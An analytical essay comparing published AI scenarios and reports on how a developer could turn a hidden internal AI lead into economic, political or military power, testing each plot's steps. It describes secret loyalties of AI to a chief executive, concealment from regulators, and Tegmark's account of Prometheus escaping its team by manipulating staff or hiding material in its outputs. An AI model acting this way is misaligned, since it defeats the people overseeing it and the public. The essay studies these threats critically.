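# How published AI scenarios depict a developer turning an internal lead into power

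## What the scenarios describe and how they can be compared

An artificial intelligence (AI) scenario traces the development of AI through a series of imagined future events. In several widely read scenarios, one AI company runs far more capable systems internally than anyone outside can use, and somebody turns that advantage into wealth, political control or armed force. *The Last Invention of Man* (Nautilus, 2017), Max Tegmark's story of the Omega Team, is an early example. Former employees of AI companies and researchers at small institutes wrote four more in 2024 and 2025. The scenarios differ in who ends up in charge: a secret team, the US government, a committee, a single chief executive, or the AI systems themselves.

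### Why a developer has better AI than the public sees

A company that builds an AI system can use it before anyone else. Its staff test the system, train it to refuse dangerous requests and, in the meantime, use it in their own work. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call making a system available only within the developer's organisation internal deployment. They found only scattered public evidence of how long systems stay internal before release. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

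Delays like these can come from ordinary testing. Stix and colleagues also give two reasons a company might hold a system back on purpose. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a system that can do their job may earn the company more in its own laboratory than on the market. Releasing the system would also give competitors a tool for their own research. Companies now make their money by selling access to their models and compete to release them, but Stix and colleagues think this could reverse as the systems get better at AI research.

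A developer's internal model may differ from its public one in safeguards as well as ability. Researchers commonly experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Developers do not release these models to the public.

Research by AI can turn a delay of a few months into a very wide gap. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect with an *AI R&D progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster algorithmic progress runs with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes a week and a half of algorithmic progress in one week. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that get more capability out of the same computing power. *AI 2027* attributes about half of current AI progress to algorithms and the rest to more computing power, which the multiplier does not cover. The multiplier does account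 for the time that experiments take to run, so AI that doubles the speed of writing code does not by itself double the multiplier.

If a company releases each system three months after its staff start using it, and AI isn't speeding up its research, the public is three months of algorithmic progress behind. If AI makes progress 4 times as fast, the multiplier *AI 2027* gives for a "superhuman coder", the gap is a year of ordinary progress. At 25 times, its value for a superhuman AI researcher, the gap is more than six years. A rival with good AI of its own also speeds up its research and falls behind more slowly than the public, so a company can be years ahead of its customers but only weeks ahead of its nearest competitor.

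The multiplier measures speed relative to ordinary research, and diminishing returns still apply. Kokotajlo and colleagues calculate that if ordinary research would hit its limits after five to ten years, research at a multiplier of 100 would hit the same limits after roughly 18 to 37 days. A developer that reaches those limits first may then stall while others catch up.

An *intelligence explosion* is rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress that begins once AI systems do most AI research. The British mathematician Irving Good described the idea in 1965, and Tegmark's fictional team bases its plan on it. In these texts, the explosion usually leads to superintelligence, AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

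### Leads, channels and audiences

An *internal lead* is the gap between the best AI a developer runs inside the company and the best that rivals, the public or the state can use. The lead can be larger over some of these groups than over others. A lead large enough that its holder could dominate all rivals is a *decisive strategic advantage*.

A developer needs a *conversion channel*, or route, to turn an internal lead into economic, political or military power. The economic channel works through products, inventions and cheap digital labour. The political channel works through persuasion, donations, lobbying and advice that officials come to depend on. The military channel works through hacking, weapons design and hidden access to autonomous weapons. Money from one channel can fund another. The team in Tegmark's scenario, for example, uses profits from entertainment to pay for its news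 channels.

*Concealment* means keeping a capability, or its purpose, from a particular audience: rival developers, the public, the government or the company's own staff. A company can brief one audience while it deceives another. In an invented example, a company finishes a system in March that finds flaws in banking software faster than any human team. In April its chief executive demonstrates the system to the President. In May the company releases an older, weaker system, which newspapers call the state of the art. The company has concealed its lead from the public but not from the President. Rivals may have guessed at the lead if an engineer has left to work for one of them.

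Sometimes only part of a government knows about a project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, notes in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, that Congress and the Vice President did not know about the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bombs.

An AI system's purpose is easier to hide than its capabilities. Officials may know exactly what a system can do and still not know whose wishes it will follow. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and a misaligned system pursues other goals. An aligned system can still be used for a coup if the wrong person sets its goals. An AI workforce has a *singular loyalty* if it openly obeys one person or a small group rather than the law or the institution. A *secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve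 everyone. *Exclusive access* means that only a few people can use the most capable AI, or the computing power to run it, and it doesn't require the system to have any special loyalty.

### The five texts

Tegmark, a professor at MIT, wrote the Omega Team story for his book *Life 3.0*, and an excerpt appeared in September 2017. The story is illustrative and gives no dates or probabilities. A handpicked group inside a company hides its AI from colleagues, governments and the public. By the end, the group runs the planet through a network of companies and a humanitarian alliance, and Tegmark leaves its further plans open. He asks readers whether anything like this could happen and whether they would want it to.

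Aschenbrenner released *Situational Awareness*, which Kannegieter (2024) describes as a book-sized manuscript, on 4 June 2024. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) notes that he is also an AI investor, which gives him a stake in the growth he predicts. He argues from trends and historical parallels that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will lead the effort to build superintelligence. He calls this programme *the Project* and expects it to absorb the leading laboratories, which would leave power with the state and its chain of command. He describes his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive", though he also argues at length that the Project is the only sane option.

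Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. It is a narrative forecast whose stated goal is "predictive accuracy", and it draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The leading US developer is a fictional company called *OpenBrain*, which comes under the direction of an *Oversight Committee* of company leaders and government officials. In one ending, misaligned AI takes control and kills all humans, and in the other, the Committee holds power over an aligned superintelligence. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AI of this kind and that their median estimates had been somewhat later.

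Also in April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought published a threat analysis of AI-enabled coups. It examines how a small group could use AI to seize a state, and what would stop it, without committing to one sequence of events. It focuses on the dangers of singular loyalties, secret loyalties and exclusive access. The person who ends up in power could be a head of state, a military officer or the head of an AI company.

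Kastner (2025) illustrates one such case with a story, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, which the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published on 21 October 2025. In the story, OpenBrain's chief executive makes the company's AI secretly loyal to himself and ends up as the real ruler behind a powerless President. Members of the AI Futures Project estimate a 2% to 20% probability that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming AI itself does not take over. That range covers every way a chief executive might do it, and Kastner calls his plot one of a few plausible stories.

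Agreement among these authors is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent investigations would be. Kastner took OpenBrain and its timeline from *AI 2027* and drew heavily on the Forethought report, and Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both worked at OpenAI.

### What a scenario can and cannot show

A text's genre determines what would count against it. *AI 2027* is wrong about timing if OpenBrain's real counterparts fall years behind its calendar. The same delay would not count against Tegmark's story, which has no calendar. A critic of the Forethought report has to show that a route to power would not work, or that the proposed safeguards would not block it. Aschenbrenner's prediction can be tested in both ways, because he gives dates and reasons.

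Other reports use scenarios to compare possible futures rather than to predict one. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, varies two conditions: whether AI-automated research speeds progress up or progress levels off, and whether one actor dominates or several compete. It describes five futures, each with two endings, and lists the assumptions behind them. A policymaker can then compare how a proposed rule would work with and without a dominant developer, which a single storyline does not allow.

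Writing a detailed story forces its author to fill every gap, which can reveal steps the author cannot credibly explain. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recounts how the team tried to write a good ending that would hold even if a pause of two or three months were too short to solve alignment. They could not find one that seemed realistic, because a longer pause required geopolitical assumptions they did not believe.

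Writing out the chief executive's plot exposed a tension between two of Kastner's assumptions. The plot requires AI that reliably adopts the goals its developers give it, but those goals must also be hard to check, so that nobody discovers the plot. The chief executive therefore cannot check them either. The introduction for AI Futures Project readers describes this difficulty, and Kastner returns to it at the end, noting that a loyal AI and an AI that is using the chief executive look the same from the outside.

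No amount of detail makes a story probable. Each added event can only lower the probability of the whole, even when it makes the story easier to believe. Suppose a takeover story needs five steps:

1. One developer opens a large lead.
2. It conceals the lead for long enough.
3. The AI obeys the person who plans the takeover.
4. That person turns the AI's abilities into political or military power.
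5. The government reacts too late.

If each of a scenario's five steps has a 70% chance of happening, assuming the earlier steps have happened, the probability of the whole scenario is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A scenario can therefore be unlikely even when every step is likely. The result depends heavily on the estimates, and rises to about 59% if each step has a 90% chance.

The 17% is the probability of this path alone. If three other paths lead to the same outcome, each with a 5% probability, and no two of the four can happen together, the outcome's probability is 32%. So an unlikely detail in a scenario is only weak evidence that its ending is unlikely.

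Asked on AXRP how literally to take *AI 2027*, Lifland says the specific goals it gives its misaligned AI had, as he recalls, perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right, and that any other specific choice would have been unlikely too. Writing down only the likeliest event each time misleads in the opposite direction, by making the future look too uneventful. In his example, something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. An author who always picks the likeliest event will write two uneventful years, even though the chance of at least one extraordinary event in those 24 months is about 52%.

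Judging the links one at a time therefore makes more sense. Dubach did this for *Situational Awareness* in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* in May 2026. He found that most of the technology and infrastructure predictions he examined had come true or were on course, but that no laboratories had merged.

The five texts differ on four links between a developer's internal lead and power. The first is how large a lead a single developer can open. The rivals in *AI 2027* are three to nine months behind, and Kastner says his plot becomes harder if several developers stay close together. The second is how long the lead stays hidden, and from whom. The third is whether superior AI becomes power outside the laboratory at all, and through which channel. The fourth is when the state acts. Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take charge before superintelligence exists, whereas Kastner's President sets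 up the Oversight Committee only after the chief executive has secured the AI's loyalty.

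## A company that hides its AI and earns its way to power: the Omega Team and later analyses

In the story Nautilus printed, the Omega Team earns its way to power, starting with online piecework, moving on to films and technology, and spending the profits on news channels, election campaigns and a worldwide charity. The team is a small research group inside a company that sells ordinary AI products, and most of the company's other employees think the team is decades away from general AI. The chief executive has warned the team that powerful governments would even resort to kidnapping to shut the project down or steal the code, so it plans for secrecy from the start.

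### Piecework and films

The team launches its AI, Prometheus, at nine on a Friday morning, after telling friends and families that it is away on a company retreat. Prometheus runs on its own computers without an internet connection and learns from a stored copy of much of the web. It is slightly worse than the team at programming AI systems, but so fast that it can do thousands of person-years of work on redesigning itself within hours. The second version is ready by ten, and the fifth, at two in the afternoon, far exceeds the team's benchmarks. By nightfall the team puts Prometheus to work.

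The team earns its first income on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where customers pay strangers for small tasks such as transcribing audio or describing web pages. Prometheus can do about half of the types of task acceptably well. It writes a small program for only that purpose for each type, and the team runs these programs on computers it rents from Amazon. Every dollar of rent brings in more than two dollars. Customers pay after about eight hours and the team reinvests the money, so its capital doubles every eight hours. At that rate, about $18,000 on Friday night would be enough to earn $1 million on Sunday. The team stops at roughly $1 million a day because earning more would attract attention.

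Team members did most of the human work for this stage in the preceding months, when they opened thousands of worker accounts in the names of fictitious people. Customers who received good transcripts had no reason to ask who typed them.

The team then looks for something bigger to sell. It expects that a single computer game could bring in $250 million in a week, but a security specialist on the team objects that a game needs full access to the player's computer, and one written by Prometheus might use that access to spread across the internet. The piecework programs are safer because each one runs inside a simulated computer that takes in one file, outputs another and then erases its memory. The team rules out other kinds of software for the same reason. It also rejects the stock market, where new regulations limit its options and it expects lower returns than from its own products.

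The team settles on animated films and series. Prometheus finishes its first film on Sunday night, using most of that day's $1 million in rented computing power, and the team opens a streaming website the following Friday. The first episode of each series is free, and later ones cost 49 cents each. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month. After two months the site overtakes Netflix, and after three it takes in more than $100 million a day, or about $36.5 billion a year.

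Prometheus produces the scripts, pictures, voices and music, while people buy the advertising, recruit staff and speak to the press. The company claims to buy its series from independent producers in low-income regions, and it places these fake suppliers in cities such as Yakutsk, where few journalists will go to check. Staff there handle marketing and administration and tell visitors that the production team works somewhere else. The company also hires human screenwriters, who know nothing about Prometheus, and makes only animation so that nobody asks who the actors are. When commentators begin to suspect that an advanced AI is behind the series, the company pays for a disinformation campaign.

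Growing cloud computing bills would also raise questions, so the team builds its own data centres through seemingly unconnected shell companies. The data centres' staff believe they work for an ordinary cloud computing business.

### Technology, news and elections

Prometheus soon finds ways to improve the hardware it runs on. The team fears that Prometheus could escape if it controlled robotic factories, so it hires scientists and engineers at several sites and gives them research reports that Prometheus has written. The staff at each site believe the reports come from researchers at the other sites. Prometheus predicts how long people will need to understand and build each tool, and orders the reports so that the quickest and most useful tools come first. Within two years the sites are making far better computers than any that existed before, and the team keeps them for Prometheus.

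The Omega Team sells other inventions through companies that seem unrelated. A South Korean firm launches a battery that stores twice the energy of a laptop battery at half the mass, and a German one announces a wire that superconducts at room temperature. According to Nautilus, lawyers hide the ownership behind a series of intermediaries, and proxies file the patents. The story gives no sales figures for these companies. In later years, robots from the new robotics firms replace most workers in manufacturing, transport, farming and several other industries. The companies spend much of their profit hiring people for community projects, often those who lost their jobs, and donate generously to local politicians.

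The news channels open within a year of the launch, while the technology business is still growing. They are free and have no advertisements. Well-paid human journalists do much of the reporting, but many scoops come from Prometheus, which monitors the internet and credits what it finds to members of the public. In a divided country, the team runs a channel for each political faction and makes each appear to have a different owner.

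About two years after the launch, once viewers trust the channels, the team starts using them to persuade. Early coverage calms old conflicts between countries. Online courses and documentaries then lead each viewer from one video to the next, changing their opinions a little each time. The team's political programme has seven slogans, including democracy, tax cuts, lower military spending and open borders. Most of them weaken governments, whose services the team's companies then take over. Parties that adopt the programme win landslides in one country after another, with candidates Prometheus selected.

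Finally, some of the companies found the Humanitarian Alliance, saying it will coordinate their community projects. Prometheus draws up the project plans and ranks them by benefit per dollar, and the people who receive support do the work. The Alliance's budget eventually far exceeds that of all governments combined. Winning people over costs relatively little, since the poorest half of the world earned only about 4% of global income before Prometheus. The story doesn't date this last stage.

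Even in this story, the team does not gain power through commerce alone. Prometheus advises the team on whom to bribe, and carefully organised coups or uprisings topple a few dictators who refuse bribes.

### What the plot depends on

Prometheus never has a serious competitor. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson asks why one small team should be able to find, and keep secret, a simple method that makes an AI better at everything. He argues that teams developing a technology have usually had only modest leads over one another, and that human students mostly learn specific skills and are bad at applying them elsewhere. Tegmark argues that a jump to superintelligence within days would produce a single winner because others would have no time to copy it. Hanson answers that a team that grew fast enough might well stay ahead, but that this is little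 evidence of how likely such growth is.

A competitor with similar AI would hurt the commercial plan in particular, because it could offer the same piecework and films more cheaply. Its engineers would also be the most likely to recognise the Omega Team's products as the work of AI.

The plot also depends on computing power being cheap at the start and later paying for itself. The team begins with a cluster it already has, then rents more machines and only later builds data centres. Hanson objects that Prometheus learns its first paid tasks without vast amounts of hardware or large collections of past examples. If it had needed much more hardware before it earned anything, the team would have had to ask the company's finance chief or outside investors for money, and they would have wanted to know what it was for. In the story, the team doesn't have to ask because piecework starts bringing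 in $1 million a day just in time.

Governments in the story censor some news and lose elections, but they never discover Prometheus. In another version in Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), federal agents raid the company without warning, arrest the team and take the technology for the government. Tegmark thinks hiding such a large project from state surveillance would already be difficult, and that progress in AI may make it harder. He adds that the raiders could be impostors working for a foreign government or a competitor. After such a raid, somebody else might decide how to use Prometheus, whatever the chief executive had intended.

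Tegmark also doubts that the team could keep control of its AI. The story ends with Prometheus still obedient, but later in the book he says it is "highly likely" that it would escape. A review in New Left Review also notes his insistence that it would do so sooner or later. Prometheus would not have to be malicious to want to escape. If its goal is to help humanity as fast as possible, it could achieve that sooner without the team's restrictions. Tegmark compares it to an adult whom a group of five-year-olds has locked up and told to help humanity flourish. The adult may share the children's aim and still try to get out. Prometheus could, for example, manipulate a member of staff or hide something in the material it produces, which is far too much for the team to check.

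To keep Prometheus contained, the team gives up games and most other software, refuses to build robotic factories and, by Tegmark's account, spends many years on a takeover that Prometheus could complete much faster. These precautions give outsiders more time to discover the plan. A less careful team could finish sooner, with less risk of discovery, but would be more likely to lose control of the AI.

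### Apollo Research's argument

Apollo Research's report on internal deployment makes a similar claim without telling a story. Stix and colleagues warn that a company could go through an intelligence explosion internally and gain unprecedented economic and political power without outside observers detecting anything. The company they have in mind is already known to develop advanced AI, so it only needs to hide how advanced its AI is and how the company uses it.

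The argument has several premises, and in their summary of the report Stix and colleagues support some of them much better than others.

| Premise | Support in the summary | Argued or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| The most advanced AI will match or surpass human intelligence by 2030. | Predictions by unnamed experts | Assumed |
| A developer will use its best AI internally for a long time before release, or never release it. | Research staff are scarce and valuable, competition is intense, and internal use is hidden from rivals and overseers | Argued |
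| AI that does AI research will speed up its own improvement. | Each system helps to build a better one, which then takes over the research | Mechanism argued, speed assumed |
| Outsiders will not know how capable the internal AI is. | Companies may use a system before anyone has assessed it fully, and oversight of internal use is weak | Argued |
| The company can turn that AI into economic and political power without anyone detecting it. | A comparison with the analytical and strategic abilities of sovereign states | Assumed |

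The case for long internal use is the best supported because it rests on motives that AI companies already have and holds even if AI improves more slowly than the authors expect. The research loop is also plausible, but if it produced only small improvements, a company would still have far fewer resources than a state. How far one developer can pull ahead is a separate question.

The premise that outsiders cannot see the AI's capabilities depends partly on law. Stix and colleagues examined more than twenty passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union. They found that some could already cover internal use, depending on how courts and regulators read words such as "deploy". Governments can regulate dangerous products that are not for sale, as they already do with rules on handling and using chemical, biological and nuclear materials. Stix and colleagues want AI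 companies to share information on their internal systems' capabilities, evaluations and safety measures with relevant government agencies. If that became a requirement, a company hiding its AI would have to deceive the agencies as well as avoid publicity.

The argument depends most on its last premise, which is also its weakest. A company can keep a model secret by restricting who may use it, but gaining economic power involves suppliers, customers, lenders and tax authorities. The summary does not name a product the company would sell or explain why these people would notice nothing. Tegmark's story, though fictional, tries to explain this, so it is more useful for testing the idea.

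### Whether business records would expose the company

Neither the story nor Apollo's summary offers a real case of a company growing very large on AI labour without its suppliers, customers or tax records revealing that it used AI. Whether a company could do this therefore depends on what ordinary business records show.

A defender of the plan can point out that each of these parties sees very little. A cloud computing supplier sees a customer who pays the bill, a viewer sees a good film at a low price, and a tax office sees income, expenses and a payment, with little reason to look further if the payment arrives on time. None of this shows whether a person or a machine did the work. The Omega Team also divides its business among many companies in many countries, so no single supplier or tax office sees the whole. An AI as good as Prometheus could keep these companies' accounts consistent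 with one another.

Suspicion may not be enough to stop the company, either. In Nautilus' version, commentators notice a political agenda in the news channels and investment firms notice that someone keeps beating their trading programs, but neither group finds out who is responsible. By the time powerful people try to resist, events are moving too fast for them to organise.

A quieter business, such as a trading firm, could avoid some of the witnesses. It has no viewers, needs few suppliers beyond those that provide computers and data, and can refuse to explain its methods without seeming odd. Its brokers and exchanges would still record every trade, and large positions would move prices. The Omega Team expected to earn less from trading than from its own products, but a team that cared more about secrecy than speed might accept the lower earnings.

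The first objection to the plan is that the production costs are missing. If an ordinary studio spends half its revenue on making its series, an inspector would expect a company earning $36.5 billion a year to pay about $18 billion for writing, animation, voices and music. If the Omega Team's media company really pays that much to its invented suppliers, those suppliers receive billions of dollars and employ almost nobody who makes films. If it pays them much less, it has a huge catalogue that cost almost nothing to make. Moving the money to a third company only moves the problem there, because Prometheus can write perfect invoices but can't produce the thousands of animators an inspector would expect to interview.

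The Nautilus text never mentions the team's tax returns or auditors, which is a large omission because the media company takes in the equivalent of more than 200 million 49-cent payments a day. Banks and payment companies would have records of that money, and a business that overtook Netflix in two months would greatly interest competitors, tax offices and potential buyers. Even if its managers refused interviews with journalists, they could not simply refuse a tax audit.

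Some suppliers see more than a fragment of the operation. Amazon rents the computers to the Omega Team and also runs the website where the invented workers earn their money. An Amazon investigator could compare the two sets of records internally, though perhaps nobody would investigate earnings of $1 million a day spread over thousands of accounts.

The scientists are a greater danger to the plan. They receive brilliant reports from colleagues they never meet, and one phone call to another site could reveal that nobody there wrote them. Scientists care a lot about who gets credit for a discovery, so somebody would probably make that call. Every new site and company adds more people who might compare notes.

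The piecework stage could probably stay hidden, but the media company probably could not stay hidden for years. A fast-growing new business can remain mysterious for a few months. It is much harder to believe that a group of companies could come to dominate every area of technology without tax offices, banks, competitors or its own employees working out where its products came from. The lack of film crews would give them enough reason to investigate, even if they did not understand Prometheus.

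The known AI developer in Apollo's argument is in a better position. Its customers expect AI to do the work, so it doesn't need invented suppliers, and it has an obvious reason to buy enormous computing power. Its accounts could be honest without revealing that its internal model is far better than the one it sells, but they would show its revenue. If the company became as rich as a state, its investors and the tax authorities would know, even if they misunderstood the cause. It could leave fewer traces by selling less of what its AI produces, but it would also earn less.

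It is therefore believable that outsiders would not detect the company's technology, but much less believable that they would not notice its wealth. A government that noticed the wealth would still have to decide whether anything was wrong, and honest accounts from a successful AI company might give it no reason to think so.

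## Situational Awareness: the state takes the lead out of the company's hands

In *Situational Awareness*, the US government takes charge of AI research before any company has built superintelligence. Aschenbrenner expects AI to automate AI research, foreign spies to steal the results, and the technology's military value to become so obvious that Washington steps in. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, notes that he published the essays in June 2024 alongside the launch of his own investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as human experts.

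### From automated research to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner begins his argument in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, by forecasting that AI could equal or surpass the best AI researchers by the end of 2027. These researchers read papers, think of ideas, run experiments and interpret the results entirely on computers, so AI could take over their work before anyone has built a good robot.

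He estimates the size of this new workforce from 2024 prices. By 2027 he expects tens of millions of AI chips, each costing about $1 an hour to run. In 2024 a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces, so 30 million chips could produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, that output equals the thinking of about 170 million people, which he rounds up to 200 million. He sets half the chips aside for experiments and is left with 100 million automated researchers, compared with the few hundred human researchers a leading laboratory had.

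Aschenbrenner expects a millionfold increase in research labour to make progress only about ten times faster, because the new researchers would have to share the same computing power for their experiments. Critics dispute even a tenfold speedup. Algorithms had been getting about three times more efficient each year, so ten years of gains in one year would make them about 100,000 times more efficient. He compares this to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

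In his fastest version, AGI arrives in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. He also gives a slower version, in which the last parts of a researcher's job prove hard to automate. The table shows that version alongside the dates he gives for the government in *IV. The Project*.

| Date | AI research | US government |
|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | AI engineers with some blind spots speed up work by 1.5 to 2 times | Officials become alarmed and discuss a new Manhattan Project |
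| 2027/28 | AI does more than 90% of the research, and progress is at least 3 times faster | The Project is under way |
| 2028/29 | Progress is at least 10 times faster and leads to superintelligence | The Project manages the intelligence explosion |

On these dates, the government takes over just in time. On the faster schedule, if the government acted in 2028, the intelligence explosion would already be under way inside a company. Aschenbrenner is sure that the government will take over but unsure when, and he thinks a late takeover would be far more chaotic.

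### Why the laboratories cannot hold their lead

In Situational Awareness, a company hides its best AI from its customers but fails to hide it from foreign intelligence services. *Lock Down the Labs*, the chapter on security, says a spy would want the model's weights and the laboratory's algorithmic secrets. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a finished AI system, so anyone who copies the file has the system. The algorithmic secrets are the methods for building such a system.

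In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought protecting the labs' methods was more urgent than protecting their model weights. Stealing GPT-4's weights would have helped China little, but the labs were already working out how to build AGI. He estimated that their secrets were worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power, whereas US export controls on chips raised Chinese costs perhaps threefold. Thousands of people knew the most important secrets, and the companies did almost no background checks. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months.

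He most fears a later theft, in which China copies the weights of an automated researcher just before the intelligence explosion. China could then run millions of copies and start its own explosion, which would immediately eliminate an American lead of years.

Aschenbrenner thinks AI companies could resist ordinary industrial espionage, as quantitative trading firms do with methods that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He doesn't think they could resist a state that made stealing their secrets its top priority. A security expert told him that China would probably still get the model weights even if a company did everything it could on its own to protect them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a similar finding from the research organisation RAND, that stopping a determined state may be impossible without government help.

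The government would have powers that companies lack. It could vet and monitor researchers, restrict their freedom to leave, and imprison leakers. Staff would work in secure rooms, and the data centres would have military protection and no connection to outside networks. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) compares the task to Los Alamos, the town where the atomic bomb was built and which was kept off maps, and argues that AI weights would need security nobody has yet achieved.

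Aschenbrenner wants the same protection for every computer that runs the model, including those that would normally serve customers. A company cannot sell a model online if the model runs only on isolated machines. State secrecy would therefore widen the gap between the best AI and what the public can use, even if the company wanted to release its best model.

The state might still fail to protect the algorithmic methods. A later RAND report finds algorithmic insights far harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people need to know the details of any one breakthrough, which would make containment manageable.

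Aschenbrenner's historical case for secrecy comes from 1940, when the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. German scientists made a faulty measurement, had nothing to check it against, and chose heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner believes this doomed the German bomb. But Fermi kept quiet more than a year before the full American bomb programme began, so the scientists in this example guarded the secret without a state project. They had only a few results to protect, and no foreign service was trying to recruit large numbers of them.

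### From a lead in AI to a lead in weapons

Tegmark's team sells films and inventions. Aschenbrenner cares mainly about the military channel, and in *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter of Situational Awareness on China, he reasons roughly as follows:

1. The country with superintelligence has billions of automated scientists and engineers.
2. They fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.
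3. Each year of lead in AI is therefore worth more than ten years of ordinary weapons development.
4. A lead of 20 to 30 years in weapons is decisive.

Aschenbrenner's evidence for the last step is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in. The US-led coalition, with no clear advantage in numbers, destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. If a lead of two or three years in AI is worth 20 to 30 years in weapons, the leader would have the same advantage over everyone else.

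The Gulf War supports the claim that a technological lead can decide a conventional battle, although more than a month of bombing preceded the 100 hours of ground fighting. It is much weaker evidence for the third step, because the coalition fought with weapons that were already built and that crews had trained on for years. If an AI designed a better missile, someone would still have to make it. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to do so, and he accepts that robotics could add a few years of delay. A rival would face the same delay, so the leader might still be first, but the rival would have those years to react with the weapons it already owned.

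Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear arsenal too: better sensors would find submarines, tiny drones would sabotage launchers, and factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He points to an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which defenders reportedly stopped 99%. The remaining three missiles could destroy three cities if they carried nuclear warheads, so an attacker would need a far better defence than the one he cites and would have to trust it before seeing it work.

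The arithmetic also fails to explain Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of mere months could be enough. At a century of weapons development per decade, a two-month lead is worth less than two years, and armies with equipment two years apart often fight each other. He supposes instead that a few months could separate human-level AI from something much smarter, which could shut down an enemy's forces by hacking before anyone had built new weapons. The Gulf War is not evidence for this scenario, which depends on how fast AI improves and how well military networks resist attack.

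In the chapter on the intelligence explosion, Aschenbrenner also cites the Spanish conquests of the Aztec empire, by Hernán Cortés and about 500 men, and the Inca empire, by Francisco Pizarro and about 300. He credits the Spaniards' technology and their strategic and diplomatic cunning. They also had thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed many of their opponents. These cases are a better analogy for a superintelligence that turns a country's factions against each other than for one that wins through superior weapons.

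Winning battles also may not settle a conflict. Feffer, in *Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Stupidity*, recalls that the Taliban outwaited a better-equipped occupier, and describes how Iran answered an American attack by blocking the Strait of Hormuz and driving up oil prices. Aschenbrenner claims only that the leader could destroy a rival's military power. Governing the rival's territory or escaping the economic damage would be harder.

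Aschenbrenner worries that China could catch up with the United States if it also steals algorithms. He thinks it could make enough AI chips, though less efficient ones, and build more power stations than the United States. Over the previous decade, China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total.

### What is left for the company

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner imagines the government working with AI laboratories much as the Defense Department works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture of the laboratories, cloud companies and the state. He doesn't think the government needs to seize the laboratories or put their staff in uniform. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

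The companies would therefore work as contractors or partners, and could later earn money from civilian versions. Boeing built long-range bombers with the military, then used the technology for the 707 airliner. It can sell stealth fighters only to the government but passenger jets to anyone. Aschenbrenner expects the same division for superintelligence once the most dangerous period has passed. The companies could still become very rich, but they would no longer decide what the most capable AI does or when the public gets it.

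That decision would belong to the government's chain of command. Aschenbrenner finds it unacceptable for a chief executive to hold such power. He thinks a chief executive who controlled superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government without help from employees, since AI would have replaced most of them. He trusts the state more because courts, laws and customs have restrained it for centuries, and he points to generals who refuse illegal orders. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the Project's key officials.

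The technology may remove one of these restraints, the generals' ability to refuse orders. In his chapter on China, Aschenbrenner warns that an obedient robot army would free a dictator from the fear of coups and rebellions. An American president with the same army would not need those generals. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that hardly anyone has worked out how checks and balances would function inside the Project.

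*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes his claim that such a project is inevitable, arguing that the claim depends on imagining AGI as something like an atomic bomb. If AGI is more like a general supply of intelligence that goes into thousands of products, the government can keep its military uses secret and leave the rest of the industry alone, as it does with most military technology. This answers the argument from weapons better than the argument from theft, because a spy who copies a general-purpose model can adapt it for war. Even so, the government could impose strict security on private companies without taking command of them. Whether one merged project would be safer than several is a separate dispute.

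### Whether rivals would let it happen

Aschenbrenner wants democratic countries to build a lead of about two years, so that they have time to pause for perhaps six months if the AI looks unsafe. Once China sees that it cannot win, the United States would offer to share AI's peaceful benefits and stay out of China's internal affairs in return for limits on dangerous AI. He doubts that an earlier treaty would hold, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it.

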